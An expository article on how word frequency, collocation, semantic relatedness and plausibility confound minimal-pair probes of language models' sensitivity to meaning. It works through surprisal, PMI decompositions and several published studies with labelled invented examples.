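# Word frequency and plausibility as confounds in tests of whether language models are sensitive to meaning

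## What a behavioural probe of meaning measures

A behavioural probe is a test that researchers use to infer what a language model knows from its outputs or the probabilities it gives to words, without examining its internal states. Many probes look for semantic sensitivity, which is a change in the model's behaviour caused by a difference in meaning rather than by some other property of the words. Researchers usually write sentences that differ in one aspect of meaning and check whether the model treats them differently.

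Two sentences rarely differ in only one respect. Replacing "award" with "battle" in "The actor won the award" makes the event less typical, but it also introduces a word that has a different frequency and appears alongside different words in ordinary text. Any of these changes can alter the model's probabilities. A confound is a property that varies together with the one under test and could produce the result by itself. Word frequency and plausibility (how likely the described event is) are confounds that almost every probe of meaning has to address.

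### From word probabilities to surprisal

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for every word that could come next. (Strictly speaking it works with tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words.) The probability of a whole sentence is a product: the probability of the first word, times that of the second word given the first, and so on to the end. Products of many small numbers are awkward, so in practice researchers add logarithms:

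log P(sentence) = log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Surprisal is the same quantity for a single word with the sign turned round: −log p(word | preceding words). A word that is certain has a surprisal of zero, and less expected words have higher values. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and each extra bit halves the probability. Here is "The teacher bought the laptop" worked through with invented probabilities:

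| Word | Probability given the words before it (invented) | Surprisal in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/16 | 4 |
| teacher | 1/1,024 | 10 |
| bought | 1/256 | 8 |
| the | 1/4 | 2 |
| laptop | 1/512 | 9 |

Multiplying the probabilities gives about one in 8.6 billion, and adding the surprisals gives the equivalent 33 bits. Nearly every sentence is improbable as an exact string of words, especially a long one, so a low probability doesn't mean that anything is wrong with the sentence. A score is informative only when compared with another sentence's score.

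A difference in surprisal still needs interpreting. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, gives the example of "The capital of France is", after which "Paris" should have a lower surprisal than "Tokyo". The surprisal looks the same whether the model has learned the fact or only that "Paris" appears more often at the end of such statements, two possibilities that Katz acknowledges.

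### The steps of a probe

A researcher chooses a contrast in meaning, writes matched conditions (sets of sentences that are alike except for the property under test), records a score for each sentence and compares the scores. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) tested the contrast between plausible and implausible events. Most of the 391 pairs in their main set matched an ordinary sentence with a version that swapped its two noun phrases, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher." Two sentences that differ in one small respect like this are called a minimal pair. To check that people saw the contrast, the researchers had volunteers rate each sentence from 1 (completely implausible) to 7 (completely plausible), with at least 18 ratings per sentence.

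For left-to-right models, the score was the sum of log-probabilities given above. A model earned a point for each pair in which the plausible sentence scored higher, so guessing would earn half the points. The set also contained 134 control pairs in which both orders are plausible, such as a cheerleader kissing a quarterback and the reverse. The models gave comparable scores to the two sentences in these pairs, as they should if the probe responds to plausibility rather than to swapping the nouns.

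Many probes score only the critical word, the word at which the conditions differ or at which the researcher expects the effect. *COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) instead scores a fixed phrase after two different beginnings, comparing the probability of "can fly" after "A robin" with its probability after "A penguin". Because the scored words are the same in both conditions, their frequency can't explain a difference in score. A researcher can also prompt the model for a yes or no answer. Each way of taking a score from a model is called a readout.

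Behavioural probes of meaning come from psycholinguistics, where experimenters time readers or record their brain responses at a critical word. Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2019), in *Neural language models as psycholinguistic subjects*, applied these methods to neural networks to study syntax. Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, took test sentences about meaning directly from human studies. Surprisal is a natural score for such tests because, as Katz notes, it correlates with human reading times in some cases, though researchers still debate the extent of this link.

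### Four properties that come with a change of meaning

**Word frequency** is how often a word occurs in a body of text, regardless of context. Researchers often give it as a Zipf value, a logarithmic scale on which one point is a tenfold difference and 3 is about one occurrence per million words. Surprisal does depend on context, so a rare word can have low surprisal. For example, "concave" is rare but almost certain after "The opposite of convex is". In *OneStop*, a dataset of eye movements from 360 people reading English, surprisal, frequency and word length each affected reading times. Word frequency can also differ between similarly plausible sentences. "The instructor purchased the computer" describes much the same event as "The teacher bought the laptop", but "purchased" is rarer than "bought".

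**Collocation strength** is how much more often particular words occur together than their separate frequencies predict. English speakers take "a quick shower" and catch "a fast train", while "a fast shower" and "a quick train" sound slightly foreign. Swapping the adjectives changes the pairings but keeps the word frequencies the same and makes nothing harder to imagine.

**Semantic relatedness** is how close a word is in topic to its context, whether or not the sentence makes sense. It overlaps with collocation. Church and Hanks, whose work is reviewed in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), found that words with a strong statistical association, such as "drink" and "coffee", are usually related in meaning. But a related word can still be absurd in its sentence. *Retrieval (N400) and integration (P600) in expectation-based comprehension*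 (Aurnhammer, Delogu and colleagues, 2021) used German sentences in which a lumberjack sharpened or ate an axe before he stacked the wood or watched a movie. Mentioning stacking wood makes "axe" more related to the context, but it doesn't make eating an axe more plausible.

They built 140 such sets of four because simpler materials mix the two properties. In "He spread the warm bread with socks", a classic item from earlier research, "socks" is both off-topic and senseless, so either property could cause a strong response. They acknowledge that their own sets don't fully separate the two. "Sharpened" is closer to "axe" than "ate" is, so fit cannot vary there without some change in relatedness.

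**Plausibility**, or typicality, is the likelihood of the event a sentence describes, and researchers usually measure it with human ratings. It gets mistaken for predictability, which they measure by asking people to complete a sentence and counting how many choose a given word. *Explaining away the impossible* (Brockmeyer-Koch and Schimke, 2026) gives the example "Before entering, he knocked on the…". Most people expect "door". "Window" would be surprising but possible, while "straw" makes no sense. The two measures are correlated, and hard to tell apart when both have middling values. Surprisal measures predictability, so when it is used to probe plausibility, a high value may mean that a word is implausible, like "straw", or just unexpected, like "window".

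### Swapping a word and reordering the same words

One of the two main forms of minimal pair for meaning is the word-swap pair, which replaces one word with another, as in "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The swap changes how typical the event is, but the two words may also differ in frequency, in how strongly they collocate with "won" and in how closely they relate to "actor". These differences can favour different sentences. "Won the battle" is a familiar phrase, which may raise the probability a model assigns to the less typical sentence and hide the model's sensitivity to meaning. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) lists word frequency, length and the division into tokens among the surface properties that affect these probabilities.

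Researchers can control for the frequency of the scored word by changing an earlier word instead. In "The mechanic was checking the brakes" and "The journalist was checking the brakes", they can score only "brakes", which has the same frequency in both cases. The scores could still differ because mechanics are closer in topic to brakes than journalists are.

A reordering pair uses the same words in both sentences and changes only who does what to whom, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". The two sentences therefore match in word frequency, length and how related the words are as a set. Ettinger also used pairs like this, including "which customer the waitress had served" and "which waitress the customer had served".

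Reordering a sentence controls for single-word frequency but not for collocations that depend on order, and it changes plausibility as much as any word swap does. Suppose the words of "The laptop bought the teacher" have surprisals of 4, 12, 14, 2 and 11 bits. The total is 43, ten more than for "The teacher bought the laptop", which makes the reordered sentence about a thousand times less probable. Two of those ten bits arise at "laptop", before anything implausible has happened, because fewer sentences start with laptops than with teachers. Six more arise at "bought". They could reflect knowledge that laptops don't buy things, or just the near absence of "laptop bought" from the training text. Kauf and colleagues ran a baseline that measures only how strongly verbs are associated with their subjects and objects, and it chose correctly in 66% of the pairs of this type, against 50% by chance.

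These confounds are easier to control in tests of grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, treat the probability of a sentence as the joint result of how probable its message is and whether its form is grammatical. If both sentences in a pair express nearly the same message, the message's probability roughly cancels, leaving the effect of grammar. If they don't, the difference in message probability can outweigh that effect. A model may give "He went to the store herself" a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store herself" because people write about some "he" far more often than about anyone called Cordelia, and this would not show that the model misses the error. A probe of meaning can't use the same cancellation, since its two sentences convey different messages on purpose.

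### Three claims that a positive result may support

How much damage a confound does depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. Three conclusions are common, and they are not equally demanding:

1. The model tracks how likely events are.
2. The model tracks the particular contrast under test, such as who did what to whom, or whether a sentence contains a negation.
3. The model applies that contrast to unfamiliar words.

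Whether plausibility is a confound depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that a model is sensitive to how likely events are, plausibility is what the test should measure, and the confounds to worry about are frequency and collocation. If the claim is about a particular contrast in meaning, plausibility is the main rival explanation. For example, a test might use "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher" to show that a model works out who did the buying, but a model could pick the right sentence without doing so, using a rule as crude as "people come before objects".

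Ettinger's negation items show that a model can associate the right words without being sensitive to whether a sentence is true. BERT, a 2018 model that fills in missing words, was very good at preferring "bird" to "tree" as the completion of "A robin is a". But it showed no general grasp of negation on items such as "A robin is not a", where "tree" is the true completion. It had the association between robins and birds, which gives the right answer in the affirmative sentences and the wrong one in the negative sentences. BERT is long out of date, but a test of any model can't distinguish sensitivity to truth from word association if the true completion is always the typical associate.

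The role of frequency also depends on the claim. In the first two claims it is a confound, which researchers try to match across sentences. In a claim about unfamiliar words, rarity is the condition under test, so a researcher who keeps only common words can't test the claim. White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, rebuilt 67 types of grammatical minimal pair with words from three frequency bands, from Zipf values of 3.5–5.5 down to 1.2–2.2. Sentence probability fell steadily as the words became rarer. Yet in seven base models (models trained only to predict text), the share of pairs in which the grammatical sentence scored higher fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points between the most common band and the rarest. The clearest drops were in contrasts that depend on knowing the particular word, such as whether a verb takes an object. These pairs test grammar, but the same caution applies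 to tests of meaning. A model may fail on a rare word because it doesn't know the word, so the failure alone doesn't show that the model is insensitive to the contrast.

Relatedness is the confound most likely to remain when a test uses invented words. Misra and colleagues began with plain sentences about robins and penguins, then moved to "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly". No model can have memorised that a wug can fly, but a model can still pass by associating "fly" with "robin", which appears shortly before it. So they added a distractor, "A dax is a penguin", and compared the probability of "can fly" for the wug and for the dax, with both birds in the context.

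Averaged over 22 models from 2022 or earlier, accuracy was 67.1% on the plain animal sentences and 68.9% with the wug. It fell to 59.2% with the distractor before the relevant sentence and to 47.2%, no better than guessing, with the distractor in between. Another warning sign was that models got the wug version right in 41.3% of the cases where they got the plain sentence wrong, apparently passing on to the wug knowledge they had just failed to show. Today's models are far stronger, so the accuracies are of historical interest, but the sequence of controls remains a good template because each step removes a specific shortcut to the right answer.

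Later work suggests that relatedness may be part of how models generalise, and not only noise in the measurement. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) found that models extend a new property from one category to another more readily when one belongs to the other and the two are highly similar. Models can also succeed on one task with invented words and fail on another. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (Bonial, Post and colleagues, 2026) used invented words so that models could not rely on memorised text. Larger models could reinterpret a word to fit its sentence, as English speakers do when they take "the bottle" in "I drank the bottle" to mean its contents. The same models did not learn to avoid combinations that speakers avoid even though they make sense, such as "the asleep cat".

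A pattern that looks abstract may not come from abstract knowledge either. In *Exemplars in Disguise*, Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026) examined methods that had seemed to show that language models learn general classes of words before facts about individual words. They found that models that only memorise examples, with no abstract representations, could produce the same pattern.

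## How frequency, collocation and plausibility change a sentence's probability

A word can be probable in a sentence because it is common in general or because the words before it make it likely. An identity separates these two contributions, which lets a researcher work out how much of the difference in probability between two sentences could come from word frequency alone.

### Splitting a probability into frequency and context

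Write p(word) for a word's probability regardless of context, and p(word | context) for its probability after the words that precede it. The ratio p(word | context) / p(word) is the factor by which the context raises or lowers the word's probability. The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the word and its context. The probability in context is the probability without context times this ratio, so taking logarithms gives:

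log p(word | context) = log p(word) + PMI(word; context)

The first term depends only on word frequency, and the second contains everything the context contributes. A PMI of zero means that the context makes no difference, and with base-2 logarithms, a PMI of 3 bits means that the context makes the word eight times more probable. Because surprisal is negative log probability, a word's surprisal in context is its surprisal without context minus its PMI.

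Opedal, Chodroff and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Role of Context in Reading Time Prediction* that once a linear model of reading times includes word frequency, adding surprisal gives exactly the same fit as adding PMI. An effect that researchers credit to surprisal could therefore equally be an effect of PMI, which measures how strongly a word is associated with its context.

*Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics* (Hopton, Re and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for "salt" and "coriander" after "The soup was seasoned with". The surprisals in context come from mGPT, a multilingual language model. The researchers estimated word frequency in two ways, from a published frequency list and from text sampled from mGPT.

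| Bits | salt | coriander | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal in context | 2.96 | 8.58 | 5.62 |
| Surprisal without context (frequency list) | 14.62 | 20.10 | 5.48 |
| PMI (frequency list) | 11.66 | 11.52 | −0.14 |
| Surprisal without context (sampled from mGPT) | 19.63 | 31.52 | 11.89 |
| PMI (sampled from mGPT) | 16.67 | 22.94 | 6.27 |

With the frequency list, the context raises the probability of the two words by almost the same factor, and the rarity of "coriander" accounts for nearly all of the 5.62-bit gap. With the sampled frequencies, "coriander" is much rarer still, and the context raises its log probability by six bits more than that of "salt". The identity is exact, but the split between frequency and context depends on where the frequencies come from. Hopton and colleagues argue that both terms should come from the same model, because any mismatch ends up in the PMI.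 They also show that when probabilities are estimated by sampling, random error raises the resulting surprisal on average. This probably matters most for rare words, which turn up in few samples.

### How much of a frequency gap appears in context

One Zipf point is a tenfold difference in frequency, so it changes the first term of the identity by log₂(10), or 3.32 bits. "Salt" and "coriander" are about 1.65 Zipf points apart in the frequency list.

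The gap carries over in full only if the two words have the same PMI, and rare words often have a higher one. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 1, so a word's PMI can't exceed its surprisal without context. The maximum PMI is about 10 bits for a word with a Zipf value of 6 and about 20 bits for a word with a Zipf value of 3. "Concave" comes close to its maximum after "The opposite of convex is". Rare words also tend to occur in texts whose topic makes them more likely. The name of a chemical compound is very rare in general text but may be fairly common within a scientific article.

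In Opedal and colleagues' data, which come from texts that people read in an eye-tracking study, a word's surprisal without context had a correlation of 0.57 with its surprisal in context and 0.52 with its PMI. Surprisal in context equals surprisal without context minus PMI, so these correlations imply that a little over half of a frequency difference appeared as surprisal in context, and PMI offset the rest. On average, a gap of one Zipf point came to about 1.8 bits of surprisal in context.

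That average comes from natural text, where writers use rare words in contexts that suit those words. In a test sentence, a bland frame such as "She pointed at the" provides no such context for a rare word, so most of the 3.32 bits may remain.

How much word frequency affects a sentence's probability also depends on the model. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, used sentence probabilities to predict how acceptable people find sentences, and estimated how much of the frequency term to subtract for the best prediction. The best weight was below 1 (full subtraction) for every model they tested. It was generally lower for larger models, which were better at predicting rare words in context. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (2024) reports that models of all sizes learn to predict rare words late in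 training, and that larger models predict them more accurately.

Word frequency can mislead a researcher who compares models. If the plausible sentence in each pair contains the rarer word, a larger model may score better than a smaller one because rarity lowers its probabilities less, even if it is no more sensitive to meaning.

### What the PMI term mixes together

Some researchers use PMI as a score because it removes the frequency term. But PMI still combines collocation, semantic relatedness, plausibility and the contrast in meaning the researcher wants to test. No further mathematical identity separates these factors, so the researcher has to write sentences in which they vary independently.

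A word's relatedness to its context can raise its probability even when the word makes no sense there. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment with a passage about someone who visits an exhibit at an art museum and gets in "after waiting in a long…". "Line" fits, while "painting" and "toothbrush" are equally impossible. Human readers showed signs of expecting "painting", which is related to art museums, more than "toothbrush", and language models also gave it a higher probability. Plausibility can't explain this difference.

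In their own study, Michaelov and colleagues varied three properties of the final word in sentences such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the…":

| Final word | Possible event | Typical event | Related to the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | yes | yes | yes |
| patient | yes | no | yes |
| guest | yes | no | no |
| medication | no | no | yes |
| stamp | no | no | no |

They tested 35 base models on English sentences like these and on similar sentences in Mandarin. The models usually gave the typical ending a higher probability than the alternatives, but they did so less often when the alternative was related to the context. For example, they favoured "doctor" over "medication" less reliably than "doctor" over "stamp", although neither a medication nor a stamp can discover a cure. If a probe used only pairs like "doctor" and "stamp", relatedness and possibility would both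 favour the right answer, and the researcher could not tell which the model had used.

### Two worked pairs

In the word-swap pair "The farmer fed the horse" and "The farmer fed the llama", a researcher has labelled the first sentence typical and the second atypical. The first four words are identical, so any difference in the sentences' probability must come from the last word. The values below are invented.

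| Final word | Zipf value | Surprisal without context | PMI | Surprisal in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| horse | 5 | 13.3 | 6.0 | 7.3 |
| llama | 3 | 19.9 | 6.0 | 13.9 |

The sentence about the horse is 100 times more probable, so the researcher would count the pair as a success. But the context makes both words exactly 64 times more probable than usual, so the whole difference comes from their frequencies, which are two Zipf points apart. Any other context that multiplied both words' probabilities by the same factor would produce the same 100-fold difference.

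The word "llama" is rare partly because most English speakers seldom meet llamas. Word frequency therefore carries some information about the world, and subtracting its effect may also remove a little of the plausibility that the researcher wanted to measure.

In a reordering pair, such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny" from the materials of Kauf and colleagues, the frequency terms add up to the same total. Again with invented numbers:

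| Sentence | Surprisals without context, summed | PMI, summed | Surprisal of the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nanny tutored the boy | 60 | 19 | 41 |
| The boy tutored the nanny | 60 | 15 | 45 |

The four-bit difference, a factor of 16, lies entirely in the PMI, which does not separate plausibility from order-dependent collocations. Frequency may still have an indirect effect, because a model has seen fewer sentences about nannies than about boys and may have learned less about what nannies do.

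The cancellation also depends on scoring every word. Suppose the researcher scores only the last word, which is "boy" in one sentence and "nanny" in the other. Without context, "boy" has a surprisal of 13 bits and "nanny" has 18. Their PMIs with the context are 6 and 5 bits, so their surprisals in context are 7 and 13 bits. Frequency accounts for five of the six bits of difference, even though the two sentences contain the same words.

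The score a language model gives a sentence depends heavily on which words the sentence contains. Kauf and colleagues compared the scores of plausible sentences with those of their reversed versions. In five models from 2018 to 2023, the correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.95, so a sentence with a low score usually had a reversed version with a low score too. Human plausibility ratings showed no such pattern, and for sentence pairs like the one about the teacher and the laptop, the correlation was negative. Comparing the two orders within a pair removes most of this shared variation, but it remains when a plausible sentence from one pair is compared with an implausible sentence from another.

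### Messages and errors

The identity doesn't explain why a context favours a word. Hu and colleagues approach sentence probability from the writer's side: someone has a message to express and puts it into words, either grammatically or with an error. The probability of a string of words s is a sum over all the ways in which it could have arisen:

P(s) = Σₘ Σ_g P(s | m, g) P(g | m) P(m)

Here m is a possible message, and g is 1 if the writer follows the grammar and 0 if the writer makes an error. P(m) is the probability that someone expresses the message, P(g | m) is the probability that the attempt is grammatical (g = 1) or faulty (g = 0), and P(s | m, g) is the probability that the attempt produces exactly the string s.

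Some assumptions make the formula manageable. Each message has only one grammatical wording, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" count as two messages. Errors are rare, and their probability ε hardly depends on the message. For a grammatical sentence, nearly all the probability then comes from its own message:

P(grammatical sentence) ≈ (1 − ε) P(m)

For an ungrammatical string one error away from a correct sentence, with K different errors that the writer could have made, the result is roughly:

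P(ungrammatical string) ≈ (ε / K) P(m)

When both strings express the same message, the ratio of the two probabilities therefore contains only the cost of the error.

Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the eight strings that combine "The" or "A", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". GPT-2 gave these three lower surprisal on average than the other five. But "The moons emerge" had higher surprisal than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". People rarely write about several moons, and the low probability of that message outweighed the benefit of correct grammar.

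The same reasoning applies to "Cordelia went to the store herself" and "He went to the store herself". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a writer uses the wrong reflexive pronoun once in 1,000 attempts, but writes about some "he" going to the store 10,000 times more often than about a Cordelia doing so. The faulty sentence is then about ten times more probable than the correct one. "Cordelia went to the store himself" has the same intended message as the correct sentence, so the correct sentence would be about 1,000 times more probable than it.

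### Testing the framework

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, with two models for each language.

They first predicted that the two members of a minimal pair would have correlated probabilities, since both depend on the same message, and that the correlation would be weaker for pairs less closely matched in meaning. Both patterns generally appeared. The correlation alone is modest support for the framework because many other accounts also predict it for sentences that share almost all their words, and therefore their word frequencies and length.

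The second prediction was that the difference in log-probability within a pair would follow the difference in how acceptable people find the two sentences, and it did in both languages. The researchers also expected this link to weaken in less closely matched pairs, which happened in English but not clearly in Chinese. The Chinese set had only 213 items, and its pairs covered a narrower range of similarity.

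Finally, they predicted that probability would separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when sentences were not compared in minimal pairs, because their messages would then differ too. They measured how often a random grammatical sentence scored higher than a random ungrammatical one. This happened at most 75% of the time with any of five scoring methods, compared with 50% for guessing. The same models chose correctly in about 80% of minimal pairs. Leivada and colleagues had taken such overlap in scores as a reason not to use probability as evidence about grammar, but here it follows from the variety of messages.

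Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, found further signs that a sentence's probability reflects both its grammar and its message. They trained a simple classifier on the internal states of base models to tell ordinary sentences from versions with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. The classifier generally separated grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones better than probability did, but probability did better on pairs that differed only in plausibility. These results suggest that the models hold some information about grammar that is distinct from how probable a sentence is, though the classifier is not a behavioural probe.

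### Why a test of meaning cannot hold the message constant

In a test of meaning, both sentences are normally grammatical. The factor (1 − ε) is the same for both and cancels, which leaves:

log P(s₁) − log P(s₂) ≈ log P(m₁) − log P(m₂)

The two sentences in a grammar pair convey the same message, so the difference in their probabilities reflects the grammatical error in one of them. In a meaning pair, both sentences are grammatical but their messages differ, so the difference in probability reflects everything that affects how probable each message is. Giving both sentences the same message would remove the difference in meaning that the pair is meant to test.

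P(m) is the probability that someone expresses this message in this wording. It depends on how often the event happens and how often people find it worth mentioning. Newspapers report far more plane crashes than uneventful landings. "A robin is not a tree" is true, but few people have a reason to write it. Kauf and colleagues caution that how often events appear in text is a poor guide to how often they happen in the world.

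Wording also changes a sentence's probability, because the framework treats each wording as a separate message. In the study by Kauf and colleagues, human plausibility ratings for synonymous sentences, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The instructor purchased the computer", had a correlation of 0.90, while the highest correlation for the models' scores was 0.56.

If a researcher chooses two messages that are about equally probable, such as a cheerleader kissing a quarterback and the reverse, the framework predicts similar scores for both sentences. A model that ignored word order would also give them similar scores, so the scores alone can't show whether the model distinguishes the two events. The pair becomes informative only if something else, such as an earlier sentence, establishes which event happened.

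### Is plausibility a confound or part of what is tested?

Some researchers want to measure plausibility itself. An older view in linguistics, which *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* traces to Katz and Fodor in 1963, was that a word either can or cannot occur in a given context. Later models treated plausibility as a matter of degree, and modeling it became close to estimating how likely a piece of language is to occur at all. For researchers who measure plausibility, a preference for plausible sentences is evidence of knowledge about events.

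Kauf and colleagues treat surface properties such as frequency and length as confounds. In a joint statistical analysis, human ratings depended on plausibility and showed no effect of word frequency. The models' scores depended on both, but plausibility affected them much less than it affected the human ratings. The researchers concluded that a sentence's raw probability does not directly measure the plausibility of the event it describes.

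Michaelov and colleagues note that in most earlier tests of possible against impossible events, the correct sentence also described a typical event. A model could therefore pass by assigning higher probability to typical events, even if it couldn't tell possible events from impossible ones. To separate the two, they compared possible but odd sentences, such as "The car was given a parking ticket by the explorer", with impossible ones whose last word was related to the context, such as the same sentence ending in "brake". Every model scored at chance or below, and smaller models often did better than larger ones.

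This result shows that the models' earlier success depended partly on typicality and relatedness. It is weaker evidence that the models lack knowledge of what is possible. Almost nobody writes about parking tickets from explorers or from brakes, so a model could assign both sentences tiny probabilities, with either one higher, and still answer correctly if asked which event could happen. The two sentences also end in different words, so a difference in word frequency can raise the probability of either one relative to the other.

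People also make distinctions that likelihood doesn't capture. In *Shades of Zero*, a 2025 study, people could tell impossible events from inconceivable ones, although they rated both as having essentially no chance of happening. Walking through a wall, for example, is impossible but easy to imagine, while walking through a Tuesday is unimaginable. A test based on differences in rated plausibility would miss this distinction.

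The two positions suit different claims. Comparing "doctor" with "guest" is a fair test of whether a model is sensitive to how likely events are, but "guest" and "stamp" are a better pair for testing whether it is sensitive to which events are possible, because neither ending is typical.

Claims about who did what to whom are harder to classify. A model that correctly identifies the boy as the tutor could give the sentence a low probability because this event is unusual. In that case, understanding affects the score through plausibility. A model that only associates nannies with teaching could produce the same difference without identifying the roles. A researcher who statistically removes all the variation that goes with plausibility may therefore remove the effect of understanding along with the effect of word association.

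A more informative test would use a context that makes the less typical event the correct one. After "The boy was much better at algebra than his nanny, so he offered her lessons", a model that tracks who is teaching whom should assign a higher probability to "The boy tutored the nanny" than to "The nanny tutored the boy", while a model that relies only on what nannies usually do should still favour the second sentence.

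## Tracing an apparent meaning effect to its source

A sentence's surprisal is the sum of its words' surprisals, so a difference in the predicted direction can come from a word that has nothing to do with the meaning under test. To find the source, a researcher has to examine the surprisal of each word. Hénot-Mortier (2024), in *Shallowly accurate but deeply confused*, did this for a test of negated adjectives. Some models appeared to follow a subtle inference when judged by sentence totals, but in GPT-2 the difference came mainly from a word other than the one that should have produced it.

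### From "not tall" to "short"

People who hear "He is not tall" tend to conclude that he is fairly short. "He is not short" is weaker evidence that he is fairly tall, since he may be of average height. Linguists call the step from a negated adjective to its opposite the inference towards the antonym.

In 2007, the linguist Krifka attributed the asymmetry to the complexity of the wording. He assumed that every negative adjective contains a negation, which is visible in "unlucky" and hidden in "short". "Not short" is then a double negation, and a speaker who chooses it over the simpler "tall" probably means something different. "Not tall" is about as complex as "short", so listeners have no such reason to think they differ in meaning. Later researchers added that the asymmetry should be stronger where the negation is visible.

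Hénot-Mortier collected 107 pairs of English adjectives. In 48 of them the negative adjective visibly contains a negation, as in "lucky" and "unlucky" (transparent pairs), and in the other 59 it doesn't, as in "tall" and "short" (opaque pairs). Each pair went into a template adapted from an experiment with human participants:

- He is not tall. She too is short.
- He is not short. She too is tall.

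The word "too" makes sense only if the opening sentence has already conveyed the property that the next sentence mentions. If a model follows the inference, the version that goes from "not tall" to "short" should have the lower total surprisal. The study also used versions with "he" and "she" swapped, to balance any effect of gender.

The four models were GPT-2, XLNet, BERT and RoBERTa, all from 2018 or 2019. All except RoBERTa showed a significant difference in the predicted direction. The difference held for transparent and opaque pairs separately in GPT-2 and BERT, and in GPT-2 it was larger for the transparent pairs, as the theory predicts. Two other templates gave broadly similar results.

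### Where in the sentence the difference arises

The inference should affect how predictable the second adjective is. "Short" should be fairly predictable after "He is not tall. She too is", and "tall" should be less predictable after "He is not short. She too is". The inference can't affect the first adjective, because a left-to-right model has processed only "He is not" at that point.

Hénot-Mortier compared the two versions word by word. GPT-2 gave negative adjectives a higher surprisal than positive ones at both positions. At the first adjective, this raised the total for "He is not short. She too is tall." At the second adjective, it raised the total for the other version, which is the opposite of what the inference predicts. The sentence totals matched the prediction only because the difference at the first adjective was larger.

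BERT showed roughly the reverse pattern, with higher surprisal for positive adjectives at both positions. At the second adjective, this agrees with the inference. But BERT's surprisal also differed between the two versions at the subject of the second sentence, although that word is identical in both, and to a lesser extent at "too".

BERT predicts each word from the words on both sides, so the second adjective can affect predictions earlier in the sentence. The position of a difference is therefore weaker evidence of its source in BERT than in GPT-2, where a difference at the first adjective cannot depend on later words.

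### Why the same two adjectives do not cancel

Word frequency may explain the GPT-2 result. In a list of the roughly 333,000 most common English words on the web, the positive adjective in a pair was usually more common than the negative one (p ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹⁴). Transparent negative adjectives were also rarer than opaque ones, which could explain why GPT-2's effect was larger for transparent pairs.

Both versions contain the same two adjectives, so it might seem that frequency must cancel. It cancels only if rarity adds the same amount of surprisal at both positions. Suppose that "kind" has a Zipf value of 5 and "unkind" a value of 3, a gap of 6.6 bits without context. The surprisals below are invented, for a model that draws no inference at all:

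| Sentence | First adjective | Second adjective | Other words | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He is not kind. She too is unkind. | 8 | 11 | 30 | 49 |
| He is not unkind. She too is kind. | 14 | 7 | 30 | 51 |
| Difference | +6 | −4 | 0 | +2 |

At the first adjective, "unkind" has 6 bits more surprisal than "kind", so about 90% of the frequency gap remains. At the second adjective, it has only 4 bits more, or about 60% of the gap. The 2-bit difference between the positions favours the version that the inference predicts, so a researcher who compared only the totals would count this pair as a success. In general, if the frequency gap is g bits and the shares that remain at the two positions are k₁ and k₂, frequency contributes (k₁ − k₂) × g bits to the difference between the totals.

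A larger share is likely at the first position because almost any adjective can follow "He is not", so the context does little to make up for a word's rarity. By the second position, the text already contains the word's opposite. Opposites often occur near each other, so "kind" makes "unkind" much easier to predict, even for a model that ignores the word "not".

Subtracting each word's frequency from the sentence score would not remove the 2-bit difference. As in any reordering pair, the whole difference is in the PMI, although here it exists only because one word is rarer than the other.

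### What the frequency correlations leave open

Hénot-Mortier also correlated the adjectives' frequencies with the total surprisal of the sentences. In GPT-2, total surprisal was clearly lower when either adjective was more common. BERT showed no such pattern, so frequency is a less likely explanation of its result, though that alone doesn't show that BERT draws the inference.

The GPT-2 correlations fit the frequency explanation but don't prove it. Sentences with rare words nearly always have a high total surprisal, whatever else the model is sensitive to. The effect is a difference between two versions of a sentence, so a more informative analysis would test whether this difference grows with the frequency gap between the two adjectives.

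Even that correlation would be hard to interpret across all 107 pairs. Transparent negative adjectives are rarer, tend to have more tokens and contain a visible negation, so frequency, tokenisation and the linguistic theory all predict a larger effect for them. The frequency list also adds some error because it counts spellings rather than meanings. For example, "just" and "well" are among its most common positive adjectives, but writers mostly use them as adverbs.

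The difference at the first adjective could also arise because GPT-2 gives low probability to double negations such as "not unkind", as Hénot-Mortier suggests. A researcher could test this by removing "not". If frequency is the source, the gap between "kind" and "unkind" should be about as large after "He is" as after "He is not". If double negation is the source, the gap should be larger after "He is not".

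The best test of the frequency explanation would use only opaque pairs in which both adjectives are single tokens, the two are about equally common, and neither has a second common meaning. If frequency produced the original effect, the difference at the first adjective should nearly disappear for these pairs. If the model also draws the inference, a difference in the predicted direction should appear at the second adjective, where the frequency gap may have hidden it before.

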